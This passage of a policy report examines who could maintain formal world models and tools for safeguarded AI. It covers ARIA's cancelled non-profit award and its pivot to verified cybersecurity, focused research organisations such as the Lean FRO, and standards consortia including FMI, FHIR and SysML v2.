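- How would it decide whether to release a paper, a model's weights or access to a system, even to the programme's own application teams?

ARIA reserved the right to share one applicant's general ideas about governance with the others, so the competition also served as a small research project on institutional design. Most of these questions would apply equally to a steward of shared world models. The security requirements would differ, since a model of a public test grid needs much less protection than the weights of a frontier AI system.

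The non-profit had two further jobs, which appear only in the call's timetable. It was to sign off the requirements for the software tools in May 2026, and to take over maintaining the code when the software teams finished in August or September 2027. So ARIA, apparently unlike DARPA, had planned for a body to take over the work well before the last phase.

It was an awkward choice of steward, though. Dalrymple's thesis had described a secure laboratory that would have strict non-disclosure agreements and treat most of its inventions as trade secrets. The same organisation would have had to maintain an open-source project, answering strangers' bug reports and accepting their contributions. ARIA's funding would also have covered only about four months of maintenance before the programme ended. After that, maintenance would have depended on the applicant's plan for outside money.

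### How ARIA cancelled the award

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the second round was due to close on 1 October 2025, the deadline set in the April timetable. It explained the decision on 28 November in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. He said each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same. He now thought many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive in ordinary commercial models, and that a dedicated team had therefore become much less valuable.

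The decision took two conversations. Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select no team. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, and quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, who agreed too.

A conventional funder could also have declined to make an award, but it would probably have finished the competition first. By stopping early, ARIA saved reviewers' time and spared applicants some false hope. But it decided before it had all the proposals, based on a forecast about AI rather than a judgement of the teams. Any team that had spent the summer recruiting staff and asking donors for conditional promises lost most of that work. This is also ARIA's own account, in which Dalrymple explains a decision he helped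 make.

The evidence that the forecast was right is fairly good for writing code and proofs. Ammann's cybersecurity call of May 2026 cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs together with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in a verified form of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Models have improved since then.

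But every task on that benchmark began with a finished specification, and the METR chart that ARIA printed with the interview concerns software work. Neither is much evidence of whether a general-purpose model can write an accurate model of a power grid, which was the first of the non-profit's four tasks. Dalrymple might reply that engineers can check a draft and that general models are getting better at most things, including this kind of modelling. That seems plausible, although nobody at ARIA appears to have published a test of it.

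A second change weakened the case for the non-profit. In a later update on Ammann's programme, ARIA wrote that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available. ARIA gave this as a reason for dropping the planned applications in physical systems. The same reason applies at least as well to a secure laboratory, because guarding a dangerous capability achieves less once others sell it.

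### Cybersecurity first

The £18m went to tooling. Dalrymple extended the tools' intended scope beyond the control of physical systems to include the verification of software and hardware, systems of many AI agents, and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA would release everything as open source, and he hoped AI companies would train their next models on the resulting problems. A proof checker is useful for this training because a model cannot pass by satisfying a few test cases.

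Afterwards, Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple became a technical adviser to the programme, and Ammann took over as director. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, which probably helped.

In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann abandoned the strategic aim of 2024. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient to AI. Applications would begin with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped the planned second call for physical systems, but the nine existing projects could run to their scheduled end and a few might receive extensions. Under the old timetable, ARIA would have chosen two to four of these fields in July 2026 and paid for a deployable product in each.

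The call for cybersecurity teams offered £20m. A typical team of two to four people would receive £2.5m to £3.5m and work in eight-week cycles. The team would spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and then a separate red team that had watched the work would spend a week trying to break it. In the last week, the builders would read the red team's report and choose a harder target. ARIA eventually chose eight teams and gave them £22m, according to Ammann's programme. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones, and their projects end in November 2027. Further teams can apply to the programme on a rolling basis, but ARIA expects to add only a few.

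This is better management than DARPA's food-security modelling allowed, because the director gets a test result every eight weeks, while those models' forecasts took years to check. But the feedback is fast partly because the modelling problem is easier. Ammann restricts the call to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, and argues that the ways into such a system are bounded and that engineers could in principle describe them completely. The call excludes deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. An electricity grid has no comparable boundary, because a heatwave or an operator's mistake can be part of the problem.

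The programme still includes some world formalisation. ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code down to the processor and eventually to the circuit design. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and people discover the ambiguities when two implementations disagree. Turning such a document into an exact model, and then checking the model against real chips, is a small version of formalising the world. Mistakes in this kind of modelling were also part of what went wrong in the CompCert compiler.

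Ammann still expects to move towards physical systems, in energy, transport and medical devices, as the tools mature. In her thesis, she asks whether progress will justify another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to end in December 2027, so any project from such a call would have well under a year unless ARIA extended the programme.

### The missing steward

ARIA cancelled the non-profit that was supposed to maintain the software. Ammann's open questions include upkeep, which covers documentation, standards and governance as well as code. As of autumn 2026, ARIA had not named a steward in its public description of the programme, though it may be in talks with one.

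The gap is more serious for this programme than for most because Ammann's definition of success depends on what other people build after it ends. She writes in her thesis that those applications will be the most consequential. That will happen only if the tools still work in 2028 and companies that build on them can expect somebody to fix faults in the proof checker. An open licence allows anyone to take over the code but provides no funding for the work.

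The software also lost its most demanding user, the non-profit, which would have approved the requirements and then used the tools every day to write and verify models. The cybersecurity teams could fill this role, but they have no obligation to. In the newsletter article *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA tells them to use whatever AI and tooling they can get. That is good advice for teams with a target every eight weeks, but it may lead many of them to choose established proof tools over a new language that is still changing.

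ARIA funds programmes within broad themes that it calls opportunity spaces. Safeguarded AI belonged to Dalrymple's space, Mathematics for Safe AI, which ARIA folded into a newer one, Trust Everything, Everywhere, when it reorganised its portfolio in August 2026. ARIA states in a note on Dalrymple's original document that the old remit continues in full, for both future programmes and seed funding, and that the change affected no active funding. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes a broad goal that includes scientific, technological and institutional ways for people and machines to trust each other. The space also contains a programme called Scaling Trust.

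So the reorganisation changed very little for the current teams. It may matter more after 2027, when a proposal for a successor programme on world models would fall within a wider space and perhaps compete with proposals on other kinds of trust. The mention of institutions could also help someone who wanted ARIA to fund a steward, but neither effect is visible yet.

### Did flexibility work?

On a favourable reading, the ARPA model worked as its defenders promise. The director noticed that circumstances had changed, and within a few days or weeks the programme had dropped its plan to spend £18m on a two-year project that he expected to be obsolete before it finished. The existing tooling contracts continued with the same funding and objectives. In principle, Ammann's tools should still suit a grid as well as a firewall. If AI systems do learn to write good formal models without special training,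 a common language and a fast checker are the parts most worth paying for.

On the less favourable reading, the pivot preserved the tools but removed most of the reasons to build world models with them. The organisation that would have specialised in AI for world modelling was never created. The later applications, which would have tested models of physical systems in daily use, lost their funding call. The programme still has a general language and a set of software targets, but it will tend to drift towards problems that give faster feedback. Dalrymple gave the speed of feedback in information technology as a reason for the new applications.

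The original plan had not secured a home for a shared library, so this second reading goes too far if it implies otherwise. The domain models would have belonged to the application teams. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the £18m, in which case the tools would have needed another steward. Even a winner would have faced the conflict between a secret laboratory and an open project.

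Still, the argument for cancelling the award was about research. Better commercial models make it less useful to train specialised ones, but someone still has to approve changes to a shared language, pay for the servers, and respond when two utilities want incompatible things from the same tool. AI agents may soon do much of the routine maintenance, but people will have to direct them and take responsibility for the result. ARIA had given the research and the maintenance to one organisation, and it cancelled both when the case for the research no longer held.

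The flexibility therefore seems to have worked for the research but not, so far, for the maintenance. An ARPA-style agency could reduce this risk by giving the steward its own contract, separate from any research award the director might want to stop. ARIA still has about a year to do so. But by May 2026 it had committed all the money for tooling, so a steward would probably need funding from another part of the programme or from outside ARIA.

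## Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a new non-profit that carries out a whole project itself. It typically hires 10 to 30 people to work full-time on a single product for about five years, whereas the director of an ARPA-style programme pays teams that stay at their own universities and companies. The non-profit that ARIA cancelled would have been similar to an FRO. One existing FRO develops the proof language Lean and is the nearest precedent for a team that builds tools for formalising the world.

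### Work that falls between universities and companies

The idea for FROs came out of brain mapping. While working in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne found little support for medium-sized engineering teams that wanted to build scientific infrastructure (MIT, 2025). Rodriques made the case for a new kind of organisation in the last chapter of his 2019 doctoral thesis. Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields, who described the same gap. In 2021 he co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that helps set up FROs.

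Proponents of focused research organisations argue that neither universities nor companies have the right incentives for some projects. Universities reward scientists for papers and grants, but a new instrument or a large piece of software takes many people years to build and yields few publications. Universities also struggle to match industry salaries for engineers. A company can afford the engineers, but its investors expect it to capture the value it creates, which is hard to do with a dataset that everyone can use for free. Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* gives the Hubble telescope and CERN as examples of projects that neither a university laboratory nor a start-up could have carried out. According to Wu's *Focused Research Organizations* (2023), society may fund only one or two projects of that size in a generation, but many smaller ones have the same problem.

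Marblestone and his colleagues would reserve FROs for work that a university laboratory or start-up could not do without badly distorting it, partly because there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science. A common modelling language and its proof checker seem to meet this condition, because no single company could capture most of the benefit and most of the engineering would earn no academic credit. The case for models of particular systems is less clear. A utility already has a commercial reason to model its own grid, so an FRO would have to offer something the utility lacks, such as a model that operators of neighbouring grids and outside auditors can also use.

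The case that a gap exists is stronger than the case that a temporary non-profit is the best way to fill it. A national laboratory could also employ thirty engineers for five years. Convergent Research replies that such institutions respond slowly to new opportunities and that few teams with a good idea can influence a large bureaucracy. That reply seems right but incomplete. Convergent also concedes that an FRO takes much more work to fund, launch and run than a project inside an existing institution.

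### From proposal to wind-up

Anyone can send Convergent an idea, and its staff also look for bottlenecks through workshops and interviews. They show a proposal of a few pages to experts in the field, then check whether any donor is interested, because Convergent does not fund FROs itself. If one is, the founders write a much longer technical plan that sets specific milestones and explains who will use the results. Outside experts review that plan. Convergent has turned down three or four potential FROs because the technology looked too risky.

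A donor who gives $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO, and smaller donors can make their contributions conditional on its progress. Many FROs probably cost more than $10 million in total. Wu cites a report that Convergent secured $50 million in commitments for two FROs in March 2023, an average of $25 million each.

An FRO may change its strategy but not its goals, which is almost the reverse of the flexibility Dalrymple used at ARIA. In practice, the people who run FROs seem less rigid than the definition. In an interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025), Marblestone listed the balance between specific and flexible milestones among the lessons so far. Rodriques said a mission that needs three years, or seven, should get that long.

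Near the end, an FRO hands over what it has built. It may release data and software, license technology to companies, join a larger project, or spin out a company or a permanent non-profit. Convergent says much of its review before launch concerns how researchers would use the product. This is better preparation than most of the DARPA programmes had, but it does not provide anyone to maintain the product afterwards.

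### The Lean FRO

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. He and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO within Convergent in July 2023, with money from Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) sets the aim of making Lean self-sustaining within five years, which would be mid-2028. De Moura is chief architect and also works for Amazon Web Services, and Ullrich is head of engineering.

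Lean had its first official release in 2014, according to the history in Lean FRO's *About*, and its users finished moving their mathematical library, Mathlib, to the current version of the language in the month the FRO began. MIT's article therefore gives the FRO too much credit by saying it released Lean in 2024, the year Google DeepMind used the language to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The FRO's founders already had a working product, experienced contributors and a large library to test it on. A team that set out to build Ammann's modelling language would have none of these yet.

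The FRO published a plan for each year, and recently switched to half-years. The plans and results were roughly as follows.

| Period | Main plans | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to July 2024 | Speed, proof automation, documentation, a standard library and a package repository | Launched the repository and a documentation tool; the reference manual was unfinished |
| August 2024 to July 2025 | A module system, parallel processing, stronger proof automation and the reference manual | Had delivered all four by January 2026 |
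| August 2025 to July 2026 | A finished standard library, better automation and an automatic code formatter | Carried the library and the formatter over into the next plan |
| September 2026 to February 2027 | Routine independent checking of proofs, tools for AI agents and three AI projects | Under way |

In its first year the Lean FRO hired eleven people, set up two boards, closed 406 reported issues and merged 1,545 code changes. Three of its five measures of success rose, with monthly users up 49 per cent, packages up 372 per cent and university courses up 89 per cent. The fourth, the time needed to check a million lines of Lean, was harder to improve or even to interpret. The team could not reliably calculate the fifth, a measure of how productive the proof automation was, and looked for a replacement. In its review of the year, the team also acknowledged that some technical problems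 had resulted directly from its own improvements and that it had been slow to respond to new users.

The second year's plan produced more visible engineering. de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, reported that the memory needed to open all of Mathlib had fallen from 6 to 3 gigabytes. A new automatic proof method, grind, already appeared more than 2,800 times in the library. Another tool solved 96 per cent of a standard set of problems about the fixed-length binary numbers that computers use, compared with 99 per cent for the best solver, and came with a proof that its method was correct. A full-time team can deliver results of this kind, but a university group would find the work hard to justify. Outsiders still mattered. The largest reduction de Moura listed in the work of building Mathlib was 9.7 per cent, and one external contributor supplied 8.1 percentage points of it.

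The FRO fell behind on some of its promises. Rothgang (2025), in *Discussion*, a thread among Lean users, asked whether the code formatter in the plan for the third year would make his own work on formatting redundant. A year later the FRO had still not shipped it. De Moura promised in January 2026 that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library. But by September the Lean FRO (2026) planned to bring the basic parts of the library close to stability by February 2027 while it kept changing the advanced parts rapidly. A late formatter does little harm, but an unstable language would be a serious problem for world models, because each change could force a utility to repair its model and rerun its proofs.

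The FRO said it moved to half-year plans because the field was changing too fast for annual ones. AI is the main reason. For example, the FRO decided not to build a debugger because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. It also runs three AI projects. In one, Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria. Another, Palomar, is a public registry that records exactly what a proof establishes and which libraries it depends on. A steward of world models would need a registry like this for its proof certificates, and it would also have to record which version of the world model each certificate assumes.

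This work is sensible, but it has made the Lean FRO look more like a permanent software team than a five-year project with fixed goals. It is also uncertain how much of Lean's success the FRO caused. Many of the achievements in its own history belong to others, such as the Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The companies involved might have chosen Lean anyway because of Mathlib, although better tools probably helped.

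### Who pays for Lean after 2028

In its roadmap for its second year, the Lean FRO said it wanted to move to a model like that of the Rust and Linux Foundations, which support a programming language and an operating system. Its roadmap for late 2026 covers only technical work and does not mention a foundation. The team may be preparing the change separately, but it has less than two years left of its original term.

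Money looks like a smaller problem than it did. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Half went to the FRO to fund a team of five working on Lean's user interface for three years, or about $330,000 per person per year. The other half went to a new, separate Mathlib Initiative. In February 2026 the AI start-up Harmonic made its first donation. In July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation in the FRO's history, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization*. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes Amazon's support as long-term.

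So an FRO can attract money from companies that come to depend on its product, which is how free software would have to sustain itself. But Amazon, the chief architect's other employer, is now a major donor. There is no sign that Amazon has used this to direct the roadmap, and anyone can copy the code if Amazon tries to do so. Proofs are also unusually easy to check without trusting the organisation behind them. Several people have written independent proof checkers for Lean, and the FRO plans to make checking with them a routine command. Users of a world model would have to trust its steward more, because a proof checker cannot validate the model.

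### Governments begin to fund the model

More than thirty philanthropic organisations have funded FROs. Governments have done less, but the United States may soon spend far more than the donors have. On 12 December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, which, according to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative*, would fund multidisciplinary teams outside traditional academic institutions. In May 2026 NSF renamed the initiative X-Labs and promised up to $1.5 billion over a decade.

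Funding comes in phases, as described in R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*:

- Phase 0 gives each team up to $1.5 million for about nine months of planning, starting in December 2026.
- Phase 1 gives the teams that NSF keeps $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years.
- Phase 2 repeats those terms after another decision to continue or stop.

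A lab that completed both later phases could therefore receive between $40 million and $300 million. The whole budget would cover about 37 labs at the lowest amount or five at the highest.

The initiative is running late. NSF first expected to select teams in the first half of 2026, according to AIP, which publishes science policy news. It had not written the criteria for entering Phase 1 when teams were preparing their summer proposals. In late 2026 NSF's page for the initiative listed five topics and several open calls, but no winning teams. There is no evidence yet on whether a government agency can run FROs well.

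None of the five topics is about formal models. The closest is AI for physical systems, which mainly concerns robots and sensors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. Proposals are due on 7 January 2027. NSF will reject those that rely only on simulation unless they include a plan for transferring the results to the real world, and a funder of world models should probably copy that rule. NSF wants platforms that are ready for private investment, whereas Rodriques had urged it to support work that is "deeply pre-commercial or open source". A shared library of grid models fits Rodriques's description.

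ARIA's effort is smaller but closer to the subject. On 9 October 2025, days after ARIA stopped the competition for its AI non-profit, Convergent announced that ARIA would support a programme to found FROs in the United Kingdom. Scientists would spend a residency turning ideas into full proposals, and the partners wanted to launch at least one organisation. According to Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025), Convergent's staff would work with ARIA's programme directors to find bottlenecks in their fields and then "create a performer" to remove them. Two months later, Marblestone expected the programme to produce one or two British FROs in 2026. An organisation to finish and maintain Ammann's tools would be an obvious candidate, although neither ARIA nor Convergent appears to have proposed one.

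### Which parts of world formalisation would suit an FRO

Marblestone advises founders to be as concrete as possible about what they will build, rather than propose work on a general area. By that standard, an FRO should not design the meta-ontology. Ammann's theorists are still exploring many ways to describe a system, and nobody can set quantitative milestones for finding the right one. Once the meta-ontology is defined, the work becomes much more like the Lean FRO's. A full-time team could write the editor, speed up the checker, produce a manual and help the first few hundred users.

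A library for one bounded domain could also suit an FRO. For example, the FRO could build an open model of a single regional transmission grid. The target for the third year might be for the model to predict, within an agreed error, recorded disturbances that the modellers had not seen. By the fifth year, a utility might be expected to have used the model to check a real controller, and outside engineers to have updated it without the original team's help. These targets are demanding, and the team would need confidential data from the grid's owners, but a donor could tell whether the team had met them.

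It is harder to define the limits of a domain that includes people. CHI-FRO, for example, aims to produce standard machine-executable models of the human mind. Such a model might eventually describe how control-room staff react in an emergency, a description that a model of the power grid needs. A funder judging it would have to specify which behaviour it should predict, in which people, and how accurately, because a model that does well on laboratory tasks could still be wrong about a tired operator during a blackout.

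An FRO is poorly suited to building an open-ended library of the world's physical, biological and social systems, because the work has no natural finishing point. The team would have to choose milestones such as the number of models or contributors. The Lean FRO could not find a reliable measure of proof automation, even though a machine checks every proof. A world-modelling team could mislead itself more easily, because it could meet a target of a thousand models by adding many that nobody had tested. The division of work around Lean is consistent with this. The FRO maintains the language and helps with Mathlib, but the community runs the library, and Gerko paid two separate bodies when he wanted to support both.

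Endless maintenance is the other difficulty for an organisation with a fixed end date. A good engineer may leave well before that date if she doesn't know who will employ her afterwards. Marblestone says that FROs have recruited excellent people despite offering neither tenure nor company shares. That is encouraging for the building phase, but it is weaker evidence about the last year of a project, when the remaining work may be mostly repairs.

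Advocates reply that an FRO can turn into something permanent. The five-year term was a guideline, and a successful team can spin out a non-profit that keeps serving its users. Marblestone said in a December 2025 interview that "a small number" of FROs had already become new non-profits and that the first major commercial spin-outs would follow soon. He did not name the non-profits or say how they now pay their staff. He leads Convergent, so he has an interest in showing that FROs can last, but he also accepts a demanding test. He thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years, and partly by whether they create larger and longer-lasting efforts to use what they built.

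Convergent launched its first two FROs in 2021, so very few have had time to finish a standard term. The model has produced useful tools and, by Marblestone's account, a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins. It is still mostly unknown whether the organisations leave good stewards behind.

Lean is the most hopeful case, but large companies had begun to rely on it before its original funding ran out. Utilities might likewise pay for a grid model if it saved them money or a regulator required it. A model of famine in East Africa has no obvious comparable customer, so a donor who founded an FRO to build one should expect a request for more money in the sixth year.

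## Standards consortia

Companies that might pay for an FRO's product after its grant ends can organise earlier by becoming paying members of a standards consortium, alongside their rivals, customers and some universities. A standards consortium writes specifications, whereas an industry research consortium, such as the one in which the common-sense knowledge project Cyc began, pools money for research. Three existing specifications come close to parts of world formalisation. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) lets engineers connect simulation models made with different software, FHIR lets different health record systems exchange data, and SysML v2 is a language for describing complex systems such as aircraft. Nobody designed them for proofs about AI systems, so only some of their lessons apply.

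### Why rivals would agree on a language

A car maker that wants to simulate a whole vehicle needs models of the engine, the gearbox and the air conditioning. Its suppliers build these models in different specialised programs and have good reasons to keep the programs they know. ITEA's *Modelica*, a history by the European research programme that funded much of this work, calls this the key issue. Ten programs would need up to 90 one-way converters to exchange models directly, because each would have to export to nine others. A common interface reduces this to ten exporters and ten importers.

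A power grid has the same problem, since the turbine maker, the battery company and the weather service each model their own part. They need an interface to connect the models, and they also have to agree on what the numbers mean. If one model counts power flowing into the grid as positive and another counts it as negative, the two will connect without an error and give a wrong answer.

The other argument for a consortium is that firms adopt what they helped to write. SysML v2 provides some evidence for this. *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) includes statements of support from 17 companies, at least ten of which appear in the specification's credits. But a press release lists only supporters, and a firm that already plans to use a standard has more reason to help write it. FMI spread far beyond the 29 partners in the project that developed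 it, and 250 software tools now support it. Helping to write a standard probably makes a firm more likely to adopt it, but firms also adopt standards they didn't help to write.

### How a consortium produces a specification

OMG publishes a detailed account of its procedure. Other consortia differ in the details, but the main steps are similar.

1. **Join.** A company with annual revenue of $500 million or more pays $75,000 a year for full voting rights, and a university pays $550, according to OMG's *Membership Fees*. The university can vote in the working groups, which OMG calls task forces, but not in the technology committees above them.
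2. **Write the requirements.** A task force drafts a request for proposals. An architecture board of elected experts checks that it is consistent with OMG's other standards.
3. **Draft.** Companies that want to write the specification sign a letter of intent. After the deadline they can drop out, but nobody else can join them. They submit a first version, collect comments and usually end up with a single revised submission. Siegel (2013), in *Why Should My End-User Company Join OMG?*, explains that the letter is legally binding: if their draft wins, they must bring a product to market within a year.
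4. **Settle the patents.** Otherwise a member could steer the group towards a method it had patented and then charge everyone else. Contributors to FMI must license their work to the Modelica Association, the non-profit that publishes the standard, which then sublicenses it to toolmakers and users.
5. **Vote.** The task force, the architecture board, a technology committee and the board of directors vote in turn. The committee needs a two-thirds majority, and its vote can take six to eight weeks by email. The directors will not vote at all until at least one company confirms that it plans a product, as OMG explains.
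6. **Implement and correct.** OMG's *Finalization* admits that first versions tend to contain mistakes. A finalisation task force corrects them while companies build their products, and only the corrected version gets a release number.
7. **Test.** A reference implementation is a working program that shows how to interpret the text. A conformance suite runs the same cases on every tool and compares the results. OMG's procedure does not make either a condition of adoption.
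8. **Revise or retire.** Anyone may report a problem, including people outside OMG. A revision task force proposes changes, which go through the same four votes.

The health standards body HL7 asks interested people to enrol in a "consensus group" before each ballot. For the January 2026 ballot, enrolment opened on 17 November 2025 and HL7 planned to start working through the comments on 26 January (Helen Wu, 2025, *HL7 2026 Jan Ballot Announcement of Formation of Consensus Groups*). One round therefore takes about ten weeks, and an important specification may need several rounds.

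The requirement for a product is useful because it stops members from adopting a specification that nobody intends to use. But it would also rule out a standard for models with no commercial market, such as the model of famine in East Africa.

### Modelica and the Functional Mock-up Interface

Modelica is a language for writing down the equations of physical components. For example, an engineer describes a shaft as an object with two flanges and connects it to a gearbox, and the software assembles the equations of the whole machine. Researchers and small firms began developing the language in 1996. They founded the Modelica Association in 2000 and set the first annual fees at €20 for individuals and €2,000 for organisations, according to its minutes (Modelica Association, 2000).

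Fees on that scale could not have paid for the later work. In 2006 the French software company Dassault Systèmes bought Dynasim, a small firm that made a Modelica tool. Dassault then helped to organise a European project to improve the language's tools and libraries. The project's €16 million budget equalled a year's fees from 8,000 organisations at the original rate.

FMI came out of a second European project, MODELISAR, which began in July 2008. It solved the car maker's problem by standardising how the suppliers' models connect, so suppliers could keep using their own programs. A program exports its model as compiled code with a file that describes the inputs and outputs. In one common mode, a coordinating program sets each model's inputs, advances it by a short time step and passes its outputs to the other models. The partners built prototypes in about ten tools, and ITEA reports that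 they tried the interface on 25 industrial use cases.

The first part of FMI appeared in January 2010, 18 months after the project started. Modelica Association's *10 Years of FMI* (2018) counts 15 supporting tools in 2011 and 108 in 2018, and the association's *News from the FMI Project* reports 250 in June 2025. These counts do not show how often engineers use the interface or how well it works for them.

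Modelica standardises both the syntax of a model and the meaning of its equations, while FMI standardises only the interface. Under either standard, the engineer who wrote the equations must still establish that they describe the real component. FMI also makes safety proofs harder because it lets a supplier ship compiled code and keep the equations secret, which helps protect proprietary designs. A verifier would need to see the equations, or at least have a formal statement of everything the component might do. Requiring this would remove part of what made FMI easy to adopt, and suppliers might well resist.

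### HL7 FHIR

HL7 had spent years on version 3 of its standards, in which every message derived from one large abstract model of healthcare information. *Five years of FHIR* (Spronk, 2016) reports that by 2011 there were many implementations, but uptake had been stalling for years. Grahame Grieve, an Australian standards expert, later told Healthcare IT News that version 3 had "tremendous strengths" but tried to do "too much too soon" (*5 questions with Grahame Grieve*).

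HL7 had set up a task force to consider what it would do if it started again. Spronk recalls some frustration with the task force's direction, and Grieve wrote his own answer between May and August 2011, alongside his job. He asked four people for comments, and stressed in *Letter to RFH Readers* (Grieve, 2011) that people could actually use his draft for laboratory reports. HL7 took it on as a project that September. It published the first draft standard in January 2014 (Grieve, 2014, *FHIR*).

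FHIR divides a health record into "resources", such as a patient or a laboratory result, and defines the fields of each one and how programs can request it over the web. According to HL7's *Happy 10th Birthday FHIR*, the standard grew from 49 resources to 149 in its first ten years and was widely used in thousands of applications. It fixes the format and much of the meaning of the data, but a doctor cannot use it to check whether a blood pressure reading is accurate or belongs to the right patient. Grieve claimed only partial success. Health Data Management's *Grieve* reports his view that FHIR had disrupted health IT but not healthcare's "broken" processes.

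Like the meta-ontology, version 3 tried to derive everything from one general theory, and programmers had to deal with the complexity. In Health Intersections' *Resources For Health* (2011), Grieve proposed keeping the theory but moving it into the definitions, where most programmers would not have to handle it. Ammann's programme could do the same by letting a grid engineer write in familiar terms while the software translates them into the common language. The work on version 3 was still useful. Spronk says the resources would have been much harder to bring to maturity without the older models.

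### SysML v2

Systems engineers use SysML to describe the parts of a complex product, their behaviour and the requirements they must meet. The second version adds a small underlying language, KerML, which gives each statement a formal meaning. NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, says its researchers contributed a more precise modelling technique based on their earlier work (NIST, 2023).

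As a result, two tools ought to agree on what it means for a pump to start after a valve has opened, and a program could detect when another part of the design contradicts that order. The standard defines this meaning, along with a written notation, a graphical notation and an interface for other programs. It does not establish whether the real valve opens in time.

More than 200 people from over 80 organisations contributed, according to OMG's *SST AIAA Award*, but the specification lists only six primary authors. The team started in December 2017 and built a pilot implementation while writing the specification, which OMG approved in June 2025.

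| | FMI | FHIR | SysML v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium and founding year | Modelica Association, 2000 | HL7, 1987 | OMG, 1989 |
| Work began | July 2008 | May 2011 | December 2017 |
| First version | 18 months later | First proposal after 3 months, draft standard after about 2½ years | Approved after 7½ years |
| Money | Public research project, with low membership fees | HL7's revenue was $10.5m in 2024 | OMG's fees run from $550 to $75,000 a year |
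| Adoption | 250 tools (2025) | Thousands of applications, according to HL7 | 17 companies announced support (2025) |
| Known weakness | Components can hide their equations | The previous version stalled | Slow, and the conformance suite was unfinished at approval |

### Four objections

The most common complaint about consortia is that they are slow. Siegel claimed in 2013 that OMG needed 10 to 18 months to get from a request for proposals to a finished specification, and SysML v2 took about five times as long. A consortium that started on a language for world models in January 2027 and worked at SysML v2's pace would finish in mid-2034. FMI and FHIR were much faster, but a funded project wrote FMI and one person drafted FHIR.

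Defenders can reply that users did not have to wait for the final vote. The SysML team published drafts as it worked, and MBSE2022 Workshop's *SysML Version 2 Final Stretch* (2022) shows that the team had finished its KerML submission by November 2022. One company says it offered a product that supported the draft interface in 2021. This reply is good for ordinary engineering software but weaker for proof certificates, given the effort of rerunning proofs whenever the language changes.

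A slow consortium can also turn away a good idea. In 2009 an HL7 group developed hData, a simple web interface for medical records. HL7 considered it too close to a transport method, and the standard ended up at OMG. Two years later Grieve worried that HL7 would turn away his own web-based proposal too, so he and his supporters stressed its connection to version 3, although they knew it was loose.

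A second objection is that standards include many optional features, because members agree more easily if everyone's favourite feature goes in and nobody has to implement all of them. Two products can then both follow the standard and still fail to work together. For FHIR, communities publish separate guides that narrow the choices. In January 2026, HL7 Europe (2026) was balloting one guide for release 4 of FHIR and another for release 5, so even users in the same region may have to deal with two versions. Many of the difficulties in healthcare have causes other than the standard, including old software.

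The problem would be worse for world models, because a difference in interpretation may be harder to notice than a missing field in a health record. If one tool applies a voltage limit at every instant and another applies it to a ten-minute average, both may produce a valid proof, but only one proof will mean what the operator thinks it means. A common language for proofs should therefore have almost no options in its core.

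FMI's developers have moved some specialised features, such as network communication, into separate "layered standards". The steering committee may also withdraw permission to use the FMI name in a product if the product's developer leaves known errors unfixed for a long time. Testing is the more basic remedy, but it has lagged. OMG's members were still developing the conformance suite for SysML v2 when OMG approved the language. In June 2026 OMG (2026) launched exams for engineers who use SysML v2, but these do not test whether two tools interpret a model in the same way.

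The third objection is that large companies take control. Consortia have rules against this. OMG gives every voting organisation one vote. FMI's rules give companies under common ownership a single vote between them. The Open Source Modelica Consortium, which develops a free Modelica tool, allows at most 45 per cent of its organisational members to come from one country or be under one entity's control. HL7, by contrast, offers the most voting representatives to its top tier of members, who pay the most (HL7, 2025).

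But votes may matter less than staff time. Siegel tells prospective members that contributing effort increases their influence. He means this as encouragement, but a large company can spare an engineer for several years much more easily than a charity can. Dassault, for example, co-organised the project that created FMI, holds a seat on FMI's steering committee and supplies its deputy leader. It was also one of the 12 organisations that formally submitted SysML v2, and the specification's authors prepared the text with Dassault's tools.

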